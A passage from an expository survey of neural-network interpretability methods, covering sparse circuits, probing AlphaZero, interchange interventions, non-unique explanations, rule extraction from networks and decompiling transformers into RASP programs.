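Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of failure in the complete model. It closed long nested lists with too few brackets, and unmatched brackets in a comment made it close a simple list with too many.

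This is much stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because a model that subtracted closing brackets from opening ones would also do well on short lists but would not be expected to fail on long ones. The failures occur in the complete model, so the rule describes that model and not just a reduced version of it.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same method, but long lists could be hard for small models for other reasons. The evidence is more specific in the sparse model, because its failures varied with the strength of the signal that carries the average.

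The diagram of this circuit, with seven nodes and four edges, is simpler than what the search returned. Gao and colleagues removed some nodes by hand and strengthened two others to compensate. One of the deleted parts was a later attention layer that seemed only to amplify the average. To check this, they replaced its contribution with a multiple of the earlier signal, plus a constant. The model's error on general text rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so the layer was mostly but not entirely redundant.

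They left out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which together have 1,217 edges. They say they are confident about the quotation-mark circuit but only reasonably confident about the bracket circuit.

### What the method costs

Each of these explanations took a researcher about a day after the automatic search had finished. Gao and colleagues did this for three of the 20 tasks, chosen because they looked simple. They could only partly explain the circuit for the third task, in which the model tracks whether a variable is a set or a string.

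A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply full matrices and gain little from scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect sparse models to match the best dense ones.

Some nodes also take more than two values. In the bracket circuit, one signal has three levels, for text outside any list, inside one list and inside two. To test how common this is, Gao and colleagues restricted every node in a circuit to two values. Some circuits still worked, but others failed. A rule for the circuits that failed has to state amounts as well as conditions, which makes it longer and harder to check.

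Training a special sparse model also brings back an earlier problem, because its circuits explain that model and not the dense models that people use. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which convert the internal state of a dense model into that of the sparse one and back. They then changed one node in the sparse model, which carries the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

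These results suggest that the two models store some of the same information in corresponding places. They do not show that the dense model computes its answer in the same steps, and both tests used dense models with only four layers.

### How far such accounts reach in large models

Nobody has reduced a leading language model to a set of rules, and two prominent teams no longer treat a complete account as their main goal. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could measure directly. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which had long aimed to break models into understandable components and describe how these interact, now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within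 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but there are also practical reasons for the change. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output reveals less about how they reached an answer. And when a model does something harmful, investigators need to know what led to that action. A partial explanation of it can be useful before anyone can state rules for the whole model.

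*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the older goal, partly by citing the sparse circuits. It argues that circuits are becoming simpler and more faithful, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is really going on. The bracket circuit supports this, since nobody would have guessed from the model's good performance that it would fail on long lists. But the example comes from a small model and a task with two possible answers.

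Some newer work suggests that ordinary models may be easier to read than most researchers assumed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the individual neurons of language models are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they will be active. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an informal essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and proposes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

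Cammarata's main evidence comes from image models. In InceptionV1, an older model, researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, they could make sense of 99% to 100% of them. Cammarata concludes that the older model was hard to read because of design problems rather than a general tendency to pack unrelated concepts together.

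If this holds for language models, researchers could study the original network without a retrained skeleton or a specially trained sparse model. But describing every neuron would not give a rule for the network's behaviour. In the bracket circuit, a label such as "active at opening brackets" is accurate but does not explain the failures on long lists, which happen because the model takes an average in the next step.

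## Looking for a hand-written rule inside a network

The rules for the trains and the brackets came from reduced networks. But people often have a rule in mind before they look inside a network, such as the school method of adding with a carry, and want to know whether the network follows it. They can write the rule down step by step and compare the network with it.

### Four tests of rising strength

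Suppose that the answer should be "on" if A and B are both on, or if C is on. One way to work this out takes two steps:

```
m = A and B
answer = m or C
```

Another procedure gives the same answer for all eight combinations of inputs:

```
p = A or C
q = B or C
answer = p and q
```

Imagine one network with a hidden unit that outputs m, and another with two hidden units that output p and q. An experimenter who wants to know which of them follows the rule with m can use four tests:

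| Test | What the experimenter compares | Network with m | Network with p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | The answers of the network and the rule | Pass | Pass |
| Input test | The relevance of each input to the network and to the rule | Pass | Pass |
| Presence test | The hidden units' outputs and the rule's value for m | Pass | Fail |
| Interchange test | The answers after changing m in the rule and the matching part in the network | Pass | Fail |

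A rule that passes the output test describes the network's behaviour on the inputs tested, but it may fail on other inputs, and the network may compute its answers in a different way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of modular addition, where small changes to the training settings or starting weights can lead networks to learn different algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza". Some networks run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel.

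The input test compares each input's relevance in the network with its relevance in the rule. Switching off A changes the rule's answer in one of the eight cases, switching off B in one, and switching off C in three. A network that follows the rule should show the same pattern. The test is useful when the data are limited, as with the trains, where two rules agreed on every example but used different features. It adds nothing if the network and the rule agree on every possible input, because switching an input off only produces another possible input.

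Passing the presence test shows that a network's internal state contains the information in m. The network with p and q fails because both units are on when only A and B are on, and also when only C is on, but m differs between these two cases. A network that passes may still not use the information. The interchange test checks this by changing the value and observing how the network responds.

### Stockfish's concepts in AlphaZero

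In a well-known use of the presence test, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for concepts from the chess program Stockfish 8 inside the network of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Stockfish 8 has a hand-written evaluation function, which scores a position for material, mobility, king safety, threats and other features. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers also looked for 116 simpler concepts of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops.

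They trained a linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, and repeated this at many points during AlphaZero's training. A probe had 16,384 numbers to draw on, so they added a penalty that made it rely on only a few. For concepts with a numerical score, they trained on 100,000 positions from human games and tested on another 30,000, measuring success by

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

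A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that has learned nothing scores 0.

A probe can also do some of the computing itself. In the example with three inputs, A + B exceeds 1.5 exactly when m is on, so a linear probe could find m in the raw inputs of any network. McGrath and colleagues therefore trained the same probes on the raw board position for comparison. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the method could not find arbitrary quantities.

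Early in training, r² for Stockfish's total score was very low. By step 64,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, it exceeded 0.75 after ten layers. Many other concepts were also easier to predict from the internal layers than from the board, so the network had partly computed them.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the probe's largest errors at layer 10. In all 12 of these positions where the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish searches further ahead during exchanges of pieces, so its evaluation function doesn't need to account for the capture. AlphaZero's search has no such extension, so it helps if its network accounts for what can happen a little way ahead. The network therefore differs systematically from the hand-written evaluation, which an average score would not show.

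For threats and material imbalance, r² peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network probably uses these concepts in intermediate steps and then discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe cannot read. This is plausible, but a concept the network computed and never used could produce the same curve.

### Using ablation to show that a concept matters

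McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation. A probe for mobility may have detected something that only correlates with mobility, such as the number of open lines on the board. It is difficult to change a position so that only one concept changes, because chess concepts are entangled. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

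Ablation could provide the missing evidence. If d is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the network's internal state, the experimenter replaces the state's component along d with its average:

z′ = z − (d · z − average of d · z) × d

The direction's relevance could be computed from the gap between the predicted and actual results of games, then compared with the relevance of random directions along which the state varies equally. If removing the mobility direction increased the error far more than removing a random one, especially in positions with unusual mobility, this would be evidence that AlphaZero uses the concept.

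Replacing a direction's value with its average instead of zero avoids overrating directions that are nearly constant. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in the language model Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' outputs with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the neurons were nearly constant.

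A low relevance would not show that AlphaZero ignores the concept, since the network might hold a second copy of it. The penalty on the probes makes a second copy easier to miss, because a probe that has found one copy does not improve by using another. A high relevance would show that the network uses something along the direction, but not that it combines mobility with the other concepts as Stockfish does. To test that, the experimenter has to change the concept's value and predict what the network will do.

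### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe how to do this with two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Choose an intermediate value in the rule and the part of the network that supposedly holds it.
2. Run the rule on the source, record the intermediate value, and put it into a run of the rule on the base.
3. Do the same in the network, by copying the part's output from the source run into the base run.
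4. Compare the two answers.

In their example, the rule adds three numbers by computing x + y and then adding z. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), replacing the base's x + y with the source's gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A network that stores x + y in the chosen part should also give 12 after the same swap.

The swap is activation patching, but here the rule gives an exact prediction for every pair of inputs, including pairs where the answer should not change. Gupta and colleagues used the same swap to train networks with known circuits, whereas here the weights stay fixed.

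Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the prediction is right:

accuracy = share of pairs (b, s) where network(b, part ← its output on s) = rule(b, m ← its value on s)

The following table shows the test results for the two networks from the start of the section. The last three columns give the network's answer after the swap.

| Inputs on in base | Inputs on in source | Rule's answer with m from source | Swap m | Swap p | Swap q |
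|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B | On | On | Off | On |
| A | B | Off | Off | Off | On |
| C | None | On | On | Off | Off |

In the first row, the base has only A on, so its normal answer is "off". The source has m = 1, and putting that value into the rule changes the answer to "on". The network with m responds in the same way. Swapping q in the other network gives the right answer in this row but the wrong one in the next two.

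Eight possible bases and eight possible sources make 64 pairs. The unit that outputs m has an accuracy of 100%, while p and q have 69% each, and swapping both together gives 62.5%. The baseline for comparison is 81%, the score of a unit that affects nothing, because under this rule the swap should leave the answer unchanged for 52 of the 64 pairs. Such a unit would score zero on the 12 pairs where the answer should change, so it is useful to report accuracy on those pairs separately.

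A perfect score over all pairs also guarantees that the network passes the output test. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the network's normal answer must match the rule's. Since m affects the answer for some bases, the part's output must differ between sources with m = 0 and those with m = 1, so that output contains information about m.

The test can find a fault in a network that never makes a mistake. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give an example for the rule "A and B":

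h₁ = 0.45 A + 0.05 B
h₂ = 0.05 A + 0.5 B
answer "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1

The network is right on all four inputs, and h₁ seems to represent A and h₂ to represent B. Suppose the base has only B on and the source has only A on. The rule gives "yes" when A comes from the source and B from the base. The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, which makes 0.95, so it gives "no". It normally passes the threshold only because two small weights of 0.05 mix A into h₂ and B into h₁. Across both hidden units, the network gives the predicted answer for 26 of the 32 swaps (81.25%), compared with 24 for idle units. A single training update on one failed swap raised the accuracy to 100%.

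Larger networks seldom reach a perfect score. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tested models that judge the logical relation between two sentences containing words such as "every" and "no". A model based on BERT, which was right on 88.5% of test examples, partly followed the tree of intermediate steps that a logician would use. A simpler model, which was right on 46%, showed no such structure.

### Two programs that never disagree

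*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) studies what distinguishes two networks that always give the same answers. A network that adds numbers might store every sum separately or use one shared rule. A change to the shared rule alters many answers together, while a single stored sum can be changed without affecting the others. Two networks with the same normal outputs can therefore respond differently to small internal changes.

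For a controlled test, Lžičař wrote two RASP programs for the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b" and compiled them with Tracr. One program checks for the pair directly, while the other checks each condition separately and then combines the results. The programs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four tokens, where each token is a or b.

The compiler's records show which two directions in the residual stream hold each intermediate value. Lžičař compared these with other pairs of directions by adjusting their gains. If a part writes the vector h, and u₁ and u₂ are two perpendicular directions of length 1, the adjusted vector is

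h + α₁ (h · u₁) u₁ + α₂ (h · u₂) u₂

A gain α of 0 leaves the signal alone and a gain of −1 deletes it, so α is Mozer and Smolensky's gate minus 1. The experiment had three stages:

1. Delete the compiler's pair of directions and record how the output scores change at each position. The deletion changed 17 of the 98 answers.
2. For each candidate pair, compute how the scores respond to a slight change in each gain. Using three quarters of the sequences, find the combination of these two responses that best reproduces the recorded change.
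3. Measure the error on the remaining quarter, where 0 is an exact match and 1 is the error of predicting no change.

| Intermediate value | Compiler's pair | Best named alternative | Best of 500 random pairs | Median random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token (direct program) | 0 | 0.691 | 0.057 | 0.601 |
| Previous token (two-part program) | 0 | 0.691 | 0.030 | 0.606 |
| "Current is b" | 0 | 0.674 | 0.058 | 0.674 |
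| "Previous is a" | 0 | 0.691 | 0.009 | 0.586 |

The zeros are exact apart from rounding. The named alternatives are directions that the compiler uses for other values, and all of them had errors of at least 0.67. The random pairs are a harder comparison because the best of them had an error of only 0.009. That is clearly different from 0 in a compiled network, but noise in an ordinary trained network could easily hide such a gap.

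In two controls, the method could no longer identify the right pair. In the first, at the step that produces the final answer, all 500 random pairs matched as well as the compiler's, probably because the response there takes only two values, one for "yes" and one for "no", which two adjustable gains can fit. The second control let the signals along the two directions mix freely, which gave each pair four adjustable numbers instead of two. At least 99.8% of the random pairs then matched perfectly for three of the four intermediate values.

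The compiler's pair also has an advantage in the main experiment, because deleting that same pair produces the response to be explained. Lžičař therefore presents the method as a way to test a specified hypothesis rather than discover one. The experiment confirms that internal changes can separate right from wrong candidates within a network, but it doesn't identify which of the two programs an unknown network runs.

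### A carry that passes but does no work

In a trained network, an intermediate value may be spread over many units. Experimenters therefore often train a mapping that converts the internal state into new coordinates, swap one coordinate, and convert back. A more flexible mapping makes the test easier to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. The paper also reports 100% interchange accuracy on the task with two names even in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

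Allowing only linear mappings rules out such extreme cases. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that a linear mapping can still connect two directions that have nothing to do with each other in the network's own computation. A simplified case shows how. Suppose that part of the internal state of a network that adds two-digit numbers consists of two numbers:

- c is 1 if the ones digits produce a carry, but no later part reads it;
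- t is added to the tens digit by later layers, but it is 0 on every ordinary input.

The network gets its real carry from somewhere else. An experimenter now uses the coordinates u = c and v = t − c, so that t = u + v. Replacing u with its value from the source changes t to

t = (carry in source) − (carry in base)

For the base 27 + 64, the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For the source 18 + 11, the carry is 0. After the swap, t is −1 and the network outputs 81, which is the result of the school rule for 27 + 64 without the carry. The output matches the rule's prediction for every pair, so the network passes perfectly, although it never uses c.

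Sutter and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. A slightly extended rotation of the internal state gave a coordinate that behaved like the carry when swapped. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. If all ones digits are equally common, 45% of sums need a carry, so removing the only copy of the carry should lower accuracy far more.

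The interchange test therefore needs to be paired with ablation. The swap shows that changing a coordinate can control the answer, while ablation tests whether the network depends on it in normal operation. Sutter and colleagues point out that language models can compensate for missing parts, so the small fall after ablation is strong evidence against the carry but not proof.

They also propose a check that does not rely on ablation. They moved the internal state to many points in the plane spanned by the two dimensions and recorded the network's answer at each. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, ordinary inputs lie in the regions that produce the matching answers. For the false carry, all ordinary inputs lay in a region where the answer did not change, and only the swaps moved them out of it.

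### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without a flexible mapping, one network can pass the tests for many different rules. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to check exhaustively. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1.

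They searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they listed every subnetwork, ran each one alone, and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to describe every neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". A description counted as valid if some threshold divided the neuron's outputs into 0s and 1s that matched the gate. In the second method, they started with two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the formulas' intermediate values with 100% interchange accuracy.

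| Search | What passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Circuits | 85 |
| Descriptions in logic gates | 535.8 per circuit on average, 45,543 in all |
| Formulas | Both of the two tested |
| Ways of locating the two formulas in the network | 159 |

In another network of the same size, they tested all 56 XOR formulas up to a certain length, and four passed. When they increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five and trained networks on various logic gates, the median number of gate descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect locations rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect location. Training a network on several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates.

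Many of the 45,543 descriptions probably differ very little. The paper lists the descriptions of one circuit in full, and two of them are identical except for the output neuron. Neuron u is off only when exactly one input is on, and neuron v is off only when both inputs are on. The output neuron computes "not u" in one description and "v and not u" in the other. These agree on all four inputs because u and v are never off at the same time.

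An interchange intervention could distinguish these two. The experimenter runs the network with one input on, so that u is off, and copies in the value of v from a run with both inputs on. "Not u" then gives 1, and "v and not u" gives 0. The first search did not include such swaps, so its total overstates how many explanations would pass them. The 159 locations are stronger evidence because they all passed every swap.

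Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. It is less clear how common the problem is in language models, where nobody can list every circuit. Yavuz tested three language models with one to two billion parameters on questions that need two steps, such as naming the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. Copying the outputs of 12 neurons from a question about the main character usually made the models prefer the intermediate answer.

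Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 3 of the 10 questions where the whole group changed one model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own. The same was true for 7 of 10 questions in another model and 7 of 8 in the third. This was more common when the model's original preference was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results.

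### Three replies

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues note that defenders of trained mappings have made similar arguments. But such a standard has to specify which predictions matter, because the false carry correctly predicts the effect of every swap but is badly wrong about the effect of ablation.

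Another reply is to make the criteria stricter. Preferring the smallest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They are more hopeful about requiring an explanation to account for everything in the network, including a causal reason for each part that it leaves out. Gupta and colleagues require something similar by penalising any influence from parts outside the intended circuit. Restricting the mapping also helps, but given the results on random networks and the false carry, it isn't obvious how much to restrict it. A mapping may miss a value that the network uses if it is too simple, or can appear to reveal an unused one if it is too flexible.

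The remaining reply is to accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate with either Lagrangians or Hamiltonians. The two formulations describe the world differently but predict the same results for every experiment. The comparison fits only explanations that no intervention can tell apart, which rules out "not u" and "v and not u", because a single swap would show that at least one of them is wrong.

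Sun and Toneva test only whether two networks work in the same way, so they do not have to choose a description. They make variants of one network that share its method by altering parts that do not affect its answers. They then check whether a second network's internal states resemble those of the variants as closely as the first network's do. On a scale from 0 to 1, their networks built from different sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43 to each other, but only 0.01 to networks built from counting programs. If the method also works on ordinary networks, an experimenter could build a network from the hand-written rule and compare it directly with an ordinary one, without first deciding which neurons hold which intermediate value.

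## Extracting a program from the network and comparing it with a written one

An interchange test requires a rule chosen in advance, and a single network can pass the test for several different rules. Researchers can also start with the network, turn its weights into explicit rules, and then compare these with the rules a person would have written. Mozer and Smolensky tried this three years after they introduced their relevance measure.

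### RuleNet

McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky (1991), in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*, describe RuleNet, a network that learns to transform strings of symbols. Each rule has a condition and an action. An invented example is "if the string begins with a vowel, swap its last two symbols". The network has to discover both the rules and the categories they use, such as vowels. Its training repeats three steps:

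1. Train the network on examples for a while.
2. Extract the rules that its weights currently come closest to expressing.
3. Put these rules back into the network in exact form, and continue training.

McMillan and colleagues call this iterative projection. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe the extraction as sorting weights into two groups, one with a large positive value and one with a value of zero. Suppose a condition has weights of 3.7, 4.2, 0.4 and −0.3 for four possible symbols. Rounding them to 4, 4, 0 and 0 gives the condition "the symbol is one of the first two". If this condition is wrong, the errors it causes change the weights, and the next extraction can produce a different rule.

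RuleNet learned and generalised better than the other kinds of network McMillan and colleagues compared it with. They also applied it to language, where it learned to assign roles to the parts of a sentence, such as who acts and who is acted upon. The rules came from examples, so there was no expert's version to compare them with. The repeated rounding also makes RuleNet unlike an ordinary network. Its rules describe it well because its training forces it to follow rules, so the method can't show whether networks follow rules without being forced to.

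### From expert rules to a network and back

Towell and Shavlik began with rules from the biological literature and used a network to correct them, since the rules could be incomplete or wrong. Their main task was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins. The 14 original rules required particular bases (A, C, G or T) at two contact sites, about 10 and 35 positions before the gene, and a pattern thought to give the DNA a suitable twist. The rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences in the data, 53 of which were promoters, so their accuracy was 50%.

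Towell and Shavlik inserted the rules by giving each named condition its own unit and each dependency a large weight. They also added many connections with small weights, which let the network learn conditions the experts had missed. Then they trained the network with backpropagation and turned it back into rules.

The obvious way to extract rules is to list every combination of inputs that switches a unit on. Suppose that a unit has a threshold of 4.5, weights of 3 from B, C and D, and a weight of −3 from E. Four rules describe it:

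- B and C and D
- B and C and not E
- B and D and not E
- C and D and not E

A unit with 30 inputs already has over a billion combinations to check. Towell and Shavlik noticed that such lists often hide a simpler pattern, here "at least 3 of B, C, D and not-E". Their method, MofN, looks for rules of this form directly:

1. Group the connections into each unit by similar weight.
2. Give every connection in a group the group's average weight.
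3. Delete groups that never matter.
4. Retrain the thresholds, with the weights fixed.
5. Write each unit as a rule, and simplify it where possible.

In one example, a unit has three heavy connections with an average weight of 6.1 and four light ones with an average of 1.1. One heavy input and all four light inputs add up to 10.5, while two heavy inputs alone add up to 12.2. If the threshold lies between these values, the light inputs can never change the result, and the rule is "at least 2 of the 3 heavy inputs".

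Step 3 also tests each group on data. Towell and Shavlik set the group's contribution to zero on every training example and kept the group only if this switched the receiving unit on or off at least once. This test is close to Mozer and Smolensky's definition of relevance, but it applies to a group of connections and measures the effect on the next unit instead of the final error. Towell and Shavlik cite *Skeletonization* and call rule extraction "an extreme form of pruning".

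### What the DNA rules had learned

On new sequences, the extracted promoter rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than the rules from four other methods, one of which edited the experts' rules without using a network. On a second task, finding the boundaries at which cells cut unneeded sections out of copied genes, the original rules were 61% accurate. The extracted rules again did as well as the network, but no better than a standard method that learns decision trees from examples alone.

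The extracted promoter rules differ from the originals in two main ways. They drop the conditions about the twist of the DNA entirely, and they accept partial matches. An original rule for the site at position −35 demands every base in a pattern, whereas one of the new rules is

10 < 4.0 × (matches to TTGAT) + 1.5 × (matches to TCC) − 1.5 × (matches to a list of harmful bases)

Three matches to TTGAT contribute 12, which is enough unless harmful bases at both of the other positions lower the total to 9. This is harder to read than the original, but it replaces part of a network with about 3,000 connections. Two of the other methods also dropped the twist conditions or seldom used them, which suggests that the network's result reflects the data and not just a quirk of its training.

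Towell and Shavlik also measured fidelity, which is how often the rules and the network gave the same answer on the training examples. It was 99% for promoters and 93% for the boundaries. But when the network was wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% and 31% of the time, respectively. The high overall figures therefore come mostly from examples that both get right, and the rules do little to explain the network's mistakes.

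Two artificial puzzles with known rules were used to test whether training and extraction would repair rules that had been deliberately damaged. On the easier puzzle, the method recovered the exact rules after four of five kinds of damage, and the correct rules with a few useless conditions added after the fifth. On the harder puzzle, the network could not learn even its training examples after 7 of 15 kinds of damage, but the method returned the correct rules after the other eight.

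The main restriction is that the network must start from rules. The extracted rules reuse the names of the original conditions, and these names are accurate only if training has not changed what the units stand for. Towell and Shavlik found that the units' meanings were usually stable, but they warn that meanings can shift greatly when the original rules lack a term that the network needs.

### Translating a transformer exactly

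In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extract programs from small transformers that they trained in the standard way, with no rules built in. The programs are written in D-RASP, their dialect of RASP, which uses softmax to select positions so a line of code can express the graded attention of a real head.

A program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Both are one-hot vectors, lists of zeros with a single 1 that marks which token or position it is. The residual stream at position i begins as E token(i) + P pos(i), where E and P are learned tables. The attention score from position i to position s is then

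score(i, s) = (E token(i) + P pos(i))ᵀ QᵀK (E token(s) + P pos(s))

where Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. Multiplying this out gives four terms, which pair token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each becomes a separate select line with its own matrix. For the token–token term, the matrix is EᵀQᵀKE, and its rows and columns stand for tokens. The entry in row 7 and column 3 shows how strongly a position that holds a 7 attends to one that holds a 3. The translation thus replaces the network's unlabeled dimensions with ones that have names.

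Later layers work the same way, because the stream remains a sum and the translation can trace every term back to tokens, positions or the output of an MLP layer. Layer normalisation is the obstacle, because its divisor depends on the whole stream and so cannot be split among the terms. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a fitted constant. They prove that if this replacement is exact, the program computes the same function as the transformer.

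The complete program is also enormous, at 16,201,616 lines. Each layer has four heads, and each head makes its own version of every variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. Passing each variable through its own MLP then doubles that number. Over four layers, 2 variables become 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. The select lines pair every variable with every other, so the last layer alone needs 4 × (2,000² + 2,000) = 16,008,000 of them, including those that depend on only one variable.

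### From 16 million lines to three

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by fitting gates on its connections, with a penalty λ for each gate that stays open. They measure the error against the model's own predictions.

For most connections, a closed gate supplies a learned constant, as in Li and Janson's optimal ablation. To avoid writing out all 16 million lines, the researchers first prune connections between whole heads and MLP layers, then expand what is left into paths and prune those, and finally prune individual select lines. They also try to replace each MLP that has several inputs with a sum of simpler ones, which they fit to preserve the model's output.

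Different values of λ give programs of different lengths. Huang and colleagues choose the shortest one whose match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the model, is at least 90%. For answers of several tokens, every token has to agree. A program that agrees on 99.9% of tokens, with independent errors, would therefore match only about 90% of 100-token answers.

The remaining lines still contain learned matrices and MLPs. Huang and colleagues try to replace each of these with a primitive, a simple operation from their handwritten library. The primitives for attention include "same token", "previous position" and "every third position". Those for MLPs include leaving the input unchanged and keeping only its largest entry.

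The four-layer model with 16 million lines finds the most frequent letter in a string. Its final program has three lines:

1. Average the one-hot vectors of all tokens so far, which gives each letter's share of the text.
2. Use these shares as the scores for the answer, and ignore the special markers.
3. Apply softmax.

A one-layer model trained on the same task started with 56 lines and ended with essentially the same program.

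### Which models yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Some tasks were algorithmic, such as copying, counting and sorting. In others, the model had to list every symbol that could come next in a string from a formal language, which is a set of strings defined by a rule.

| | Tasks with a model that generalised to longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Tasks without such a model | Of these, decompiled |
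|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Three of the nine successes with formal languages were easy because the programs need no attention. One outputs a constant, and the other two look up the current symbol in a table.

A more interesting program checks nested brackets up to four deep. It has only the share of each symbol in the text, as in Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, which failed on long lists because it compared an average with a fixed threshold. The new program avoids this by using the marker at the start of the text. There is always exactly one such marker, so its share shrinks as the text grows. The program allows another opening bracket if

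share of opening brackets − share of closing brackets < 4 × share of start markers

At a depth of 3, this compares 3/8 with 4/8 in a text of 8 tokens, and 3/80 with 4/80 in a text of 80. The length cancels out, which explains how the model can handle texts longer than those it trained on.

### Copying a string

In the copying task, the model reads a list of different numbers and a separator, and then has to repeat the list. In simplified form, the extracted program is

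```
previous = the token one position back
next     = the token at the position where "previous" equals the current token
answer   = next, or the end marker if no number stands out
```

For the list 7, 3, 9, it works as follows:

| Current token | Position the program finds | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | The first number (a special case) | 7 |
| 7 | The one preceded by 7 | 3 |
| 3 | The one preceded by 3 | 9 |
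| 9 | No number comes after 9 | End marker |

Library primitives replaced every operation in this program. According to Huang and colleagues, the program is the mechanism that theorists had already proposed for transformers that copy strings that have no repeated tokens. Its second step is an induction head, a well-known pattern that researchers have also found in large language models.

A programmer might instead count how many numbers the output already contains and fetch the next one by its position. Both methods work when all the numbers are different, but in the list 7, 3, 9, 3, 5, the extracted program finds two positions preceded by 3 and cannot determine whether 9 or 5 should follow. Testing the model on such lists would show whether it copies the way the extracted program does. The results for related tasks fit this explanation. No model learned to copy strings of two symbols with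 many repetitions in a way that generalised to longer strings, but models did learn to copy strings in which single tokens repeat and pairs of neighbours do not, and their programs match two tokens instead of one.

One of those models changed its method during training. After 3,300 steps, its program compared the current token and the one before it in two separate select lines and added the scores. By the end, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into one variable, and a single select line did the matching. The model was over 99% accurate on the longest strings at both points, so its accuracy did not reveal the change. The later program matched its model on only 91% of inputs, compared with 99% for the earlier one.

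### Sorting without a ready-made primitive

The program for sorting a list of numbers has five lines. For each token, a select line gives the most attention to numbers slightly larger than the current one, and less to even larger ones. Suppose the list is 10, 15, 4, 9 and the model has just output 4. If the attention score falls by 1 for each step away from 4, the softmax gives 9 a weight of 73%, 10 a weight of 27% and 15 almost nothing. An MLP then turns this mixture into a clear choice of 9. After 15, no larger number is left, so the attention spreads out, which makes the MLP output the end marker.

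People usually write this program differently in RASP. The sorting network that Lindner and colleagues compiled works out each number's final position in the list and moves it there. The trained model instead repeatedly finds the next larger number, without computing positions. This method suits a model that produces its answer one token at a time.

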